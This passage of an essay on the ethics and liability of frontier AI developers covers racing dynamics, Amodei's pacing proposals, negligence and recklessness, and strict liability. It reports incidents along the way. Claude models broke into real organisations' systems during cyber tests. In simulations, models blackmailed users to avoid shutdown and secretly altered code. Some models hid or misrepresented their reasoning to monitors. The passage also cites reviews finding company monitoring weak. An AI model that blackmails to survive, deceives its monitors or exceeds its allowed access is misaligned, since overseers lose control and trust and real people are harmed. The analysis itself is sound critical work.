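The firm is equally careful in every row. The rows differ only in its effect on the pace of AI development, and that difference turns 80 million expected deaths avoided into 80 million caused. Someone who accepts Bostrom's case for speed would object that arriving sooner also saves lives. If each year gained is worth as much as a 0.8-point cut in the risk, the net effect of losing a year of safety work is equivalent to a 1.2-point increase in the risk, and the break-even point moves from six months to ten months. The firm should still stay out if it would bring AI forward by a year.

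Nobody can measure these quantities precisely. Estimates of the total risk run from a few percent to about half, so one point is a very small improvement to be confident about, especially for people who want to build the technology and expect to grow rich from it. Several firms may also make the same calculation. Suppose five firms join, each thinking it is the careful one and each bringing AI forward by three months. If only one of them is right, its care lowers the risk by 1 point, but the five firms' combined acceleration raises it by 2.5, leaving it at 12.5 percent.

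A firm that honestly investigated its effect on the race but reached the wrong conclusion deserves much less blame than one that ignored that effect.

### Whether newcomers speed up their rivals

The best evidence that developers speed up their rivals is Google's response to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Altman had wanted someone other than Google to develop advanced AI first, but the release led Google to move faster. Google's managers declared a "code red", and the company announced a competing chatbot within about ten weeks and merged its two main AI laboratories in April 2023. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, said he wanted people to know that Microsoft had made Google dance.

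Anthropic had a working version of Claude by the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly because it feared setting off a race. OpenAI then released ChatGPT, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. Defenders of replaceability can fairly say that Anthropic's restraint delayed the public release of such a system by only a few months. But the same events show that one company's decision to release a product can change what other companies do.

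Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He says Anthropic has tried to manage this tension and has at many points given up revenue or much of its lead. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that a company racing to superintelligence in order to set an example induces others to race too. He thinks this is a bad bargain if even the best company's precautions are inadequate. The bargain is harder to justify because, as Amodei also admits, a company can still raise its rivals' standards from second place, though less powerfully.

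Rivals follow the leading AI company closely. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which roughly matched o1, a model OpenAI had previewed four months earlier. If the next company is only months behind, one company that stops alone cannot delay the technology for long. But followers are close partly because the leader shows them what works and often sells access to a model they can study. If the leader stopped, the followers might also slow down.

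People can be wrong about whether they are in a race. Fear of a German bomb drove many physicists to join the Manhattan Project, but almost all of them stayed when Rotblat left because there was no German bomb to beat. Anyone who relies on a rival to justify dangerous work has to keep checking what the rival is doing and be ready to leave when that justification no longer holds.

### Whether rivals copy restraint

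Some good practices have spread. Anthropic published a policy for managing catastrophic risks in September 2023, OpenAI published one that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Amodei describes recruitment as one way this happens. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few such messages, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the effect but suspects that some candidates praise a practice because they want the job, which would give other companies a false idea of its importance.

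Most of what companies have copied from one another is easy to adopt compared with delay. They have also copied one another in loosening their commitments, as OpenAI and then Anthropic did because of what rivals might do.

In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms. Scientists largely complied until a conference at Asilomar, California, agreed on safety rules in February 1975. This pause was easier than pausing AI would be, because few laboratories could do the experiments and hardly anyone stood to lose a market. But Berg's group also asked everyone to stop at once, instead of stopping alone and hoping that others would notice.

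### What the defence commits developers to

A company that builds dangerous AI only because others would do so must prefer that every company, itself included, slow down. It should therefore seek an agreement, accept outside checks and make clear that it would slow down if the others did. If it does none of this, it is probably building the AI for some other reason.

Many people inside the companies have accepted part of this commitment. According to Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, more than 1,100 of them published an open letter on 28 July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which later reached 1,171 signatures. They warned that automated AI research could push capabilities beyond people's ability to understand or control them, while each company and country faces intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow". They did not ask for a slowdown, but asked the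 American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing AI development across the whole frontier.

The signatories included senior people such as Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a personal comment that the world is locked in a deadly race and nobody is willing to stop alone. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted the laboratories to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. His demand is reasonable, because a company that waits for the government to solve the problem can keep racing in the meantime.

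In September Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators roughly the access its employees have, so that others could check whether it kept its commitments. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government support because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Democratic governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He now thinks an extra year or two, if researchers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk.

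VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Altman agreed within hours, and that Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the direction. On 29 September, six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Eleven weeks after Amodei's essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement.

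Agreement with China looks even harder. President Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026), although the White House set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

At the end of November, Amodei outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and government power to block dangerous training or releases. The speed limit would be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much stronger model to improve its successors. Anthropic will try a 14-day version on its own. According to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Anthropic has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January,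 mainly to improve security and alignment.

These steps would probably gain little time. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that a 60 to 90 day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. It estimates that the six-week training delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) finds that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both estimates come from versions of the same model of AI progress, so their agreement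 is only weak evidence that they are right. Still, both fall far short of the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks Amodei is offering to slow down to about 85 km/h when Amodei ought to stop the car. Developers could object that several companies are building AI and any of them could endanger everyone, so one company stopping helps much less than Häggström implies.

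That objection does not apply to a pause by everyone, which Amodei also opposes. He calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". Rivals may make it infeasible, but he considers it undesirable because AI has great benefits and he believes people can build it safely. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman propose limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but they also say it is imperative to keep building smarter AI. These are reasons to build AI even if nobody else would. They may be good reasons, but a company that relies on them is not in Y's position and has to justify taking the risk.

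Lifland's proposal fits the replaceability defence better. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused and seemed determined to race, American companies would resume research as slowly as they could without losing. He thinks international agreement is probably necessary because making the risk very small would take many years, and the American lead over China is much shorter than that.

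### The charge of regulatory capture

Critics suspect the companies want rules mainly to protect themselves from competition. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, made this charge against Amodei's November plan. VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, but that these costs are too high for the many small custom models that businesses use. Some people who want regulation share the suspicion. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls Trump a fool for saying no regulation is needed, but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to devise the rules.

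Sacks's argument is strong against audits and embedded evaluators if a law imposes them on small companies. A law can avoid much of this problem by covering only the largest developers, but it would then miss dangerous small models. The argument is much weaker against a waiting period for models that advance the frontier, which would not burden a start-up far from the frontier and would give the leader's closest rivals time to catch up. Even if Amodei's motives were entirely selfish, legislators would still have to decide whether the rule made people safer, and they could write it without him.

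According to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), Sacks also thinks the companies should slow down by themselves and ask for nothing in return. He has a point, because Anthropic's six-week delay shows that a leading company can slow down a little without waiting for permission. The lack of a law therefore does not excuse doing nothing. But a company that stopped for years might lose the lead to its least careful rival, and a government that leaves the pace to the companies makes that outcome more likely.

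## When creating a danger is blameworthy: negligence, recklessness and excuses

A company that builds a dangerous model without adequate justification acts wrongly, but it may deserve severe blame or very little, depending largely on what it knew or should have known about the danger.

Douglas follows Feinberg in calling people reckless if they knowingly create an unreasonable risk, and negligent if they create one without realising it but are at fault for not realising. Douglas imagines that you set fire to a field one dry summer to clear the brush, and the fire spreads beyond your land. You were negligent if you never thought about how to control it, and reckless if you knew it might spread but lit it anyway because you didn't care.

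Feinberg's forms of negligence include judging a risk too hastily, not paying attention, and weighing a risk conscientiously but with bad judgement. They also include wilful blindness, such as avoiding the weather forecast because you suspect it is bad. Wilful blindness is close to recklessness, since you can hardly avoid a fact on purpose without some idea of what it is. Criminal courts in England and America often treat wilful blindness as equivalent to knowledge.

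### Whether carelessness deserves blame

Almost everyone agrees that reckless people deserve blame. But a doctor who prescribes a drug without checking her patient's allergies doesn't know that she is endangering him, so in one sense she never chose to. If blame requires a bad choice, punishing her looks like punishing someone who has done nothing wrong. For this reason, some legal theorists, including Larry Alexander, Kimberly Ferzan, Michael Moore and Heidi Hurd, doubt that people deserve punishment for negligence.

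In *'But What Does that Say About Me?'*, Greenberg compares two replies. Hart argued that people have mental as well as physical capacities. The mental ones include the capacity to think before acting and to tell a dangerous situation from a harmless one. If the doctor had these capacities and a fair opportunity to use them, she could have checked. We can say this as confidently as we say that a thief could have chosen not to steal. She would have an excuse if her memory were defective.

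Joseph Raz held that people are responsible for some failures of their ability to act on reasons, as well as for its successes. The failure must fall within their "domain of secure competence", the range of things they can do easily and reliably. A driver who forgets to check his brakes and hits the car in front is responsible, because he could easily have remembered. He would not be responsible if dementia meant that remembering took superhuman effort. Raz thought we benefit from being responsible for our lapses, because our self-respect depends partly on being competent.

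Greenberg objects that a person can fail to use a capacity without the failure reflecting badly on him. For example, a man who rushes out to comfort a bereaved friend may forget to shut his gate, and his dog may get onto the road. He could have remembered, but his forgetting hardly shows that he doesn't care about other people. Greenberg concludes that blame requires both the capacity to do better and some ill will or lack of concern. This seems right, and much negligence is still blameworthy on this view, since people often fail to notice a danger because they don't care enough to look.

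Hart's condition is easy for a company to meet. It can hire people to check one another's work, and it can keep records so that nobody has to rely on memory. You can also tell fairly well how concerned a company is from how many people it assigns to safety and what happens when they raise an alarm.

Raz's condition is harder to apply. Any software company has the secure competence to keep a test computer off the internet, but nobody has the secure competence to control a system more capable than people. Even if this means a developer isn't responsible for failing to control such a system, the decision to build it was well within the developer's competence. Similarly, someone who can't handle a racing car may be unable to avoid a crash at top speed, but he could have chosen not to drive it.

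Some of the past year's incidents look like ordinary negligence. In four cybersecurity tests, Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. The models lacked the anti-hacking safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released products, so it was especially important to check the connection. Anthropic didn't find one January break-in until August, because its first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it. The outside partner that built the tests may share the blame. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and notified everyone affected, which counts in its favour but doesn't undo the original lapse.

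*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's own assessment of its models, points out another lapse. For eleven months, Anthropic didn't notice a gap in its classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests, and this affected its assessment of the risk from chemical and biological weapons. On Greenberg's view, we would need to know why nobody noticed. The gap would show a lack of concern if Anthropic had skimped on checks to release models sooner, but the company would deserve much less blame if a well-staffed team had checked sensibly and still missed it.

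### What developers knew

A company that foresees a catastrophe and carries on should be accused of recklessness rather than negligence. Developers who have told the public that AI might kill everyone cannot say that the danger never occurred to them. They also knew a good deal about how it might arise.

In 2025, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues reported that models from across the industry would, in some simulated situations, blackmail a user to avoid being shut down. They have since described models that secretly changed code and helped users commit fraud, again in simulations. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Hubinger, posting as evhub, wrote that most current models were pretty well aligned but was very worried about future ones. The post began as a document for colleagues at Anthropic, and Hubinger thanks Jared Kaplan, one of the company's founders, for discussing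 it, so the worry had reached the company's leadership by late 2025.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot study of the risk that AI agents inside AI companies would go rogue. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the study in February and March 2026. Four months later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, those with aims or behaviour their developer did not intend, from "very low" to "low". Its *Risk Report* (2026) also lists ways this rating could be wrong. For example, models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and dangerous abilities may appear suddenly as models grow.

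METR's reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), assessed that rating in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because Anthropic's training or safeguards would have prevented one. They called the company's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

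METR reached similar conclusions about the danger that AI will speed up AI research beyond what people can manage. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that this risk was very low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR accepted that the risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

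On this evidence, using the July models was probably not reckless with regard to extinction risk. But that reassurance depends on the models being weak, so it disappears as they improve. Similarly, a car with doubtful brakes may be safe enough at walking pace, but that doesn't justify driving it on the motorway.

Anthropic and OpenAI both have models much stronger than any they have released. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said many employees no longer believe these models can be safely released, and that in internal tests the models have been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control. Some models hide their reasoning or misrepresent it to the people monitoring them. Some insiders think researchers can fix these problems, while others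 want the companies to stop training new models. Employees also told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company's responsibility begins in training. It also said it may hold back even to its own disadvantage, as it had when it delayed training a recent model.

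Mills's sources are anonymous, and a fear that executives will choose profits is not evidence that they have done so. The article is better evidence of what executives know. If so many employees hold these views, executives either know about them or have deliberately avoided finding out, and wilful blindness would be a poor excuse. Anthropic's reply also raises the standard it must meet, because a company that thinks a model can be dangerous without being released needs a good reason to believe that its own use of the model is safe.

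### Whether the risk is justified

Someone who knowingly takes a risk isn't reckless if the risk is reasonable. Douglas contrasts a driver who speeds through a city to get a badly injured person to hospital with one who speeds for fun. The first driver knows that she might hit somebody, but she has a good enough reason to speed. She would lose that justification if an ambulance were already at the door, or if she didn't slow down at crossings. So a risk is reasonable only if the benefit justifies it, there is no reasonable way to get the benefit more safely, and the person taking the risk does what she can to reduce it.

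The second requirement is the hardest for frontier developers to meet. Cures for cancer might justify some risk to everyone. But Amodei himself thinks that extra time for research could greatly reduce the danger, so there is a safer way to get the cures if all the companies will take it. His justification for continuing now therefore depends heavily on the replaceability argument.

Amodei may sincerely believe that the risk his company takes is justified, but a sincere belief doesn't rule out recklessness. A driver who thinks that catching the start of a football match justifies racing past a school is still reckless. She may deserve less blame than a driver who knows that nothing could justify his speed and doesn't care, but how much less depends on how she formed her belief. Someone can be fully aware of a danger and still be negligent in judging whether it is justified, for instance by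 accepting a convenient argument too quickly. A developer who stands to make a fortune while risking everyone's life should be very suspicious of arguments for going ahead.

### Whether candour makes it worse

When a developer says publicly that its work might kill everyone, critics can treat the statement as a confession, and defenders can treat it as a sign of good faith.

Both are partly right, because admitting a danger makes blame easier to establish but does not make anyone more blameworthy. Suppose the farmer with the dry field tells his neighbours that the fire may spread, and then lights it. His warning proves that he was reckless and not merely negligent. But he was reckless because he knew the risk, and he would have known it even if he had kept quiet. He would have been more blameworthy if he had said nothing, because his neighbours could not have wetted their roofs or tried to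 stop him.

If people blamed candid developers more than silent ones, companies would learn to keep quiet, or to avoid tests whose results they might have to disclose. But silence is a poor defence in a field like AI, because a developer that has never mentioned extinction can still read what its competitors say about it. Douglas notes that scientists belong to close communities that routinely discuss the implications of their work, so it is fairly easy to work out what one of them should have considered.

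Candour reduces blame more when it helps the people in danger. A general warning that AI could end the world helps them little, while specific admissions, especially embarrassing ones, are more useful. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits Anthropic with volunteering alarming facts, including an occasion when agents with access to sensitive resources ran without restrictions or monitoring. Anthropic also disclosed that its training had put pressure on the reasoning its models write out, which could teach them to write what graders reward. Other developers can avoid these mistakes now that they know about them.

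Anthropic has been less forthcoming at other times. In a letter to Congress, it said that the break-ins during its tests were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later retreated from that position, and its own assessment in September judged the models' behaviour misaligned. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei accepts the company could have handled the letter better. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster, which is a respectable reason, and METR was free to publish its main conclusions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents deep access for outsiders as a way to be publicly accountable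 without publishing secrets, but the public still has to take METR's word for much of the assessment.

You don't get permission to create a danger by warning people about it, however fully. The farmer's neighbours have not agreed to the fire just because he told them about it, and his honesty is no reason for them to put up with it.

### The excuses developers offer

**Unforeseeable behaviour.** Happe and colleagues observe that the actions of AI agents are hard to explain both before and after the fact. But to be blameworthy, a developer, like the maker of Matthias's robot dog, usually needs to foresee only the kind of thing that might go wrong. After the simulations that Lynch and colleagues described, developers had reason to expect that agents would sometimes deceive people and break rules to reach a goal. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington research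 institute CSIS, points out that experiments can neither fully explain such behaviour nor confidently prevent it, and treats this as an urgent warning. The excuse is strongest for a new kind of failure, and a developer can use it only once for each kind.

**Disagreement among experts.** LeCun thinks AI doom is very unlikely. A developer that had studied the evidence and sincerely agreed with him would not be reckless, even if he turned out to be wrong. At worst, it would be negligent for using bad judgement. A company whose own leaders think the danger is serious does not have this excuse. Disagreement also doesn't remove the risk, since a developer that thought the risk was equally likely to be 10 percent or zero would be facing a 5 percent risk.

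Competitive pressure is supposed to excuse a company by showing that it could hardly have been expected to resist. This differs from the replaceability argument, which is about whether stopping would achieve anything. English law accepts duress as a defence only when someone has threatened the defendant or another person with death or serious injury, and never as a defence to murder. Losing customers to a rival is a much weaker threat, and the companies put much of the pressure on one another.

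Amodei's defence of Anthropic's record makes this excuse harder to use. In October the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin criticised the company for, among other things, making deals for $500 billion of computing power and spending heavily to speed up AI research. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei answered by listing costly things the company had done for safety in the past year: putting strict biological safeguards on its models, delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. The list is good evidence that Anthropic cares about more than money. But it is also evidence that the company can resist commercial pressure when it thinks the reason is good enough, so it can't easily say that pressure left it no choice about the things Calvin criticised.

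Obeying the law is a good excuse when legislators knew about the risk and decided how much of it to allow. The American laws on frontier AI mostly leave that decision to developers, so a company that cites them as an excuse is relying on its own judgement about how much risk to allow. American courts generally treat compliance with a safety statute as evidence of reasonable care, but not proof.

Following standard practice is at best a partial excuse. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Claude Mythos 5 for hacking ability, it deliberately gave the model internet access, as was standard in its tests at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) records that in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. AISI has since changed its practice. Sensible people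 may have failed to question the practice partly because it was standard, which reduces their blame somewhat, but anyone who has read about the incident no longer has that excuse.

### The lifeguard and the bather

If a developer has a special obligation to protect people from its models, the same carelessness might be worse in a developer than in anyone else. If a lifeguard and a bather each see a drowning child whom either could easily save, and each goes back to looking at a phone, both behave appallingly. But most people would think the lifeguard behaved worse.

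Reliance is part of the explanation, as with the bank's night guard. The child's parents let him swim because there was a lifeguard. If nobody had known the lifeguard was on duty, the difference between him and the bather would be smaller. It might not disappear, since he had accepted the job and knew that he was specifically responsible for the child's safety.

Developers resemble a different bather, whose surfboard has knocked the child into deep water through no fault of her own. If she paddles away, she seems worse than a bather who merely watched, because she ignores both the child's need and the fact that he is in danger because of her. On Greenberg's view of blame, this shows a greater lack of concern. This is the best available explanation of why a developer that ignores a warning might be more culpable than a stranger with the same knowledge and control, since it doesn't count the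 developer's knowledge twice. A sceptic can still say that anyone who would watch a child drown has already shown about as little concern as a person can. If so, a developer that knowingly risks everyone's life is to blame mostly for doing that, and having caused the danger adds little.

Special obligations matter more for negligence than for recklessness, because they determine what an agent ought to have noticed, and a reckless agent has already noticed the danger. A bather who is absorbed in a novel while a child drowns behind her has probably done nothing wrong. A lifeguard absorbed in the same novel is negligent, because he had a duty to watch. Similarly, nobody outside Anthropic was to blame for overlooking the eleven-month gap in its classifiers, but Anthropic had a duty to look for such gaps.

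### Blame before any catastrophe

People usually wait for harm before they assign serious blame, but after human extinction nobody would be left to assign it. If blame had to wait for harm, a company could never be blamed for recklessly risking extinction, though it might be blamed for recklessly endangering one person.

Agents can deserve blame for creating a danger even if no harm follows. Hart's captain, for example, would have deserved blame for his drinking even in fine weather. Many countries punish dangerous driving when nobody is hurt, and California sued OpenAI over an attack that did only slight damage. Philosophers disagree about whether actual harm makes agents more blameworthy, a problem they call moral luck, but on either view agents can deserve blame for the risk itself.

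A better reason for caution is that outsiders don't know enough. They can't see the unreleased models, and companies have redacted some of the most useful evidence. This is a strong reason not to send anyone to prison, which should require proof, but a weaker reason to withhold criticism, because the companies control most of the evidence and owe an explanation in the meantime. Weaker evidence than a criminal court would need is enough for employees to refuse to work on a model, customers to leave, and legislators to demand the test results. If the evidence later shows that a company was careful, its critics can withdraw the criticism and apologise.

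## Why people may have to pay for harm they caused without fault

A company that takes all reasonable care does not deserve blame if its work hurts somebody. Under strict liability, it must compensate the victim anyway. Otherwise the victim usually bears the loss, even though she did nothing wrong either.

Suppose a construction company blasts rock for a road. It surveys the ground and uses small charges, but a crack that no survey could have found carries the shock to a distant house, where the ceiling falls on the owner. Or suppose a developer sells an AI model that helps people with epilepsy adjust their medicine, after testing it as thoroughly as anyone could reasonably ask. The model prevents several of one patient's seizures, then recommends a dose that damages her liver. The patient had benefited from the model before it injured her, but the homeowner gained nothing from the blasting.

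Making either company pay can look unjust. Steel (2025), in *Liability and Fault in Reasonableness and Risk*, lists three complaints that a careful person might make. It is puzzling that she must undo the result of something she was allowed to do. She may have had no reasonable opportunity to avoid the harm. Whether she has to pay at all is a matter of luck. The philosopher Thomas Nagel thought strict liability might have its uses in law but seemed irrational as a moral position.

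### The lorry driver and moral luck

Nagel made that remark in an essay on moral luck, the way people's responsibility seems to depend on things they cannot control. The essay began as a reply to Bernard Williams, who imagined a lorry driver running over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel worse than a passenger who saw everything. Williams called this feeling agent-regret, sorrow about one's own actions, even blameless ones. Friends will rightly tell the driver that it wasn't his fault, but they would have doubts about him if he agreed too quickly.

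Williams argued only that it would be insane never to feel such regret, not that the driver must pay the parents or that anyone may criticise him. Agent-regret suggests that people see a morally important connection between someone and the harm he does without fault, but it doesn't justify strict liability.

Nagel changed the example so that the driver had neglected to check his brakes. He will blame himself for a death if a child runs into the road, but will hardly blame himself if no child appears, though he was just as careless. Keating (2006), in *Strict Liability and the Mitigation of Moral Luck*, uses this point against Nagel. He borrows a story from Jeremy Waldron about two drivers, Fate and Fortune, who each glance at a shoe sale in a shop window. Fortune drives on safely, but Fate hits a motorcyclist, who will spend the rest of his life in a wheelchair and sues for $5 million. Such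 lapses are extremely common. A 1970 American government study cited by Keating found that good drivers in Washington made at least nine errors, on average, in five minutes of driving.

Nagel accepted that Fate, the driver, must pay because Fate contributed something to the accident. But the careful blaster also contributed something, since its explosion brought down the ceiling, so luck can't be what makes strict liability irrational. Nagel could still answer that Fate should have watched the road, while the blaster did nothing wrong. The disagreement is therefore about whether someone can owe compensation without having acted wrongly.

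Steel gives a reason to think that people may have to pay for harm they caused without fault. Suppose I reasonably but mistakenly believe that you are attacking me, and I am about to hit you in self-defence. I am not to blame, but most people think you may defend yourself. If the only way to stop me is to throw my chest containing £10,000 at me, you may do it. Steel asks why, if I injure you instead, you may not take the £10,000 afterwards when you need it to undo the injury. One could reply that stopping an attack is more urgent than paying for one. Even so, the example shows that an innocent person sometimes has to bear a loss because she endangers someone else.

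### Owning the results of one's acts

The legal philosopher Tony Honoré thought that a person can be responsible for an outcome simply because she intervened in the world, which he called outcome responsibility. In *Responsibility and Fault* (2002), he wrote that to act is to assume certain risks, and he compared it to placing a bet. A farmer who plants early and gets a warm spring keeps the profit and takes the credit, though she didn't control the weather. She can't disown the loss when a frost kills next year's crop.

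This argument fits the blasting company well. It collects its fee if the job goes smoothly, so it should also be responsible for the damage when it is unlucky, and the homeowner had no part in that bet. The patient, however, made a bet of her own. She used the model because it would probably help her, and for a time it did. Honoré's principle therefore connects the injury to both her and the developer, but it does not settle how to divide the loss between them.

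The main objection is that the principle covers too much. Gardner (2001), in *Obligations and Outcomes in the Law of Torts*, quotes Alan Brudner's complaint that strict liability would leave people with no right to act in ways that happen to injure others, even though every act carries that risk. Honoré can reply that being responsible for an outcome does not always mean having to pay for it, since he treated blame and legal liability as separate questions. But then he needs another reason why the blaster must pay while a pedestrian who faints and knocks someone over perhaps need not.

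The comparison with betting is also imperfect. In *Reasonableness and Risk*, a reply to critics of his book of the same title, Keating (2025) observes that lottery winners are entitled to their winnings but do not morally deserve them. They are entitled because they bought a ticket under known rules. People can't avoid acting, so they haven't agreed to Honoré's bets the way a gambler agrees to a bet. A company that chooses to blast rock or sell medical software is much more like the gambler.

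### Risks that nobody imposes in return

George Fletcher's *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972) offers an answer to the complaint that strict liability would cover everything. Fletcher argues that people must put up with the risks they all impose on one another, but may claim compensation for harm from a risk that is greater than, and different from, any they impose in return. A pilot endangers the people below, who pose no comparable risk to her, so she should pay if she crashes into a house, even if she flew carefully. Two pilots in the same airspace endanger each other about equally, so neither should have to pay for a collision unless she flew carelessly. Making them pay without fault would only replace each pilot's risk of bearing her own losses with a risk of having to pay for the other's.

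Fletcher's best-known example is *Rylands v Fletcher*, an English case from the 1860s in which the owner of a new reservoir had to pay after it burst into a neighbour's coal mine. Fletcher thinks the result would have been different in textile country, where many landowners had reservoirs and each exposed the others to a risk of flooding.

On this view the careful blaster must compensate the homeowner, who does nothing as dangerous as setting off explosives, but two neighboring quarries that both blast need not compensate each other. The patient also seems to have a good claim, because she poses no danger to the developer. But *The Idea of Fairness in the Law of Enterprise Liability* (Keating, 1997) points out that Fletcher used this reasoning to argue that manufacturers must compensate only bystanders, not customers. Comparing risks also ignores how the model benefited the patient, which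 seems relevant to what she can demand.

Hurd (2003), in *Nonreciprocal Risk Imposition, Unjust Enrichment, and the Foundations of Tort Law*, argues that the theory in Fletcher's article is incoherent. If the injustice lies in enjoying an activity that endangers other people, it begins when someone brings home an ocelot, a kind of wildcat, and not when the ocelot mauls a child. Fletcher should therefore want to tax people for the risks they impose, whether or not any harm follows. He should also reject the excuses he allows, such as that the person could not have known of the danger, because even someone who innocently takes your umbrella has to give it back.

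Hurd also doubts that anyone can compare risks as Fletcher requires. To find out whether a pit bull's owner endangers his neighbour more than she endangers him, we would have to consider her tractor, her pond and her child's boomerang as well as her goldfish. There is also no principled way to decide which risks are of the same kind. Because ocelots pounce from high places, a judge could class an ocelot with a safe hanging over the pavement.

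Hurd's last objection is moral. If you walk under the safe without knowing it is there, and it doesn't fall, your life has gone no worse. She accepts that the person who hung it there may be culpable, but thinks that person has not wronged you and owes you nothing.

The difficulty of comparing risks is a serious problem for neighbours with dogs and ponds, but a much smaller one for explosives or frontier AI, because most people do nothing nearly as dangerous. Hurd's point about taxing risk is harder to answer, but it may be a reason to change Fletcher's theory rather than abandon it. Nobody would be left to claim compensation after an extinction, so a company could pay for that risk only in advance.

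Unequal risks do not automatically justify compensation either. Keating contrasts *Rylands* with *Losee v Buchanan*, an 1873 case in which a New York court reasoned that people exposed to an unusual risk are compensated by their freedom to impose similar risks themselves. That also restores equality, but by allowing everyone to impose more risk on others. The farmer in Bolivia would fare badly under this rule, because she has no use for the freedom to train a dangerous model and would be less safe if her neighbours used that freedom.

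### Making those who profit bear the costs

Keating himself argues that it is unfair to leave the cost of an accident with whoever happens to get hurt when everyone who gains from the activity could share it. Most accidents now come from organised activities, such as building and manufacturing, which benefit the people who run and use them but in which some injuries are almost inevitable. On his account, the wrong in strict liability lies in harming someone without repairing the harm, not in the blasting itself.

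In an American case from 1910, a captain kept his ship tied to someone else's dock during a two-day storm, when sailing would have been foolhardy. The waves threw the ship against the dock and did $500 of damage. The court found that the captain had acted reasonably but that the ship's owner still had to pay. Keating agrees, because the shipowner had saved his ship at the dock owner's expense.

The construction company should pay for the ceiling and the homeowner's injuries for the same reason, and it can pass the cost on to whoever wanted the road. Keating also gives a good reason to compensate the patient. People who take part in an activity share its benefits, but someone it badly injures loses far more than her share. If a million users, including the injured patient, each pay an extra dollar a year, the developer can give her $1 million, and nobody has to bear a ruinous loss.

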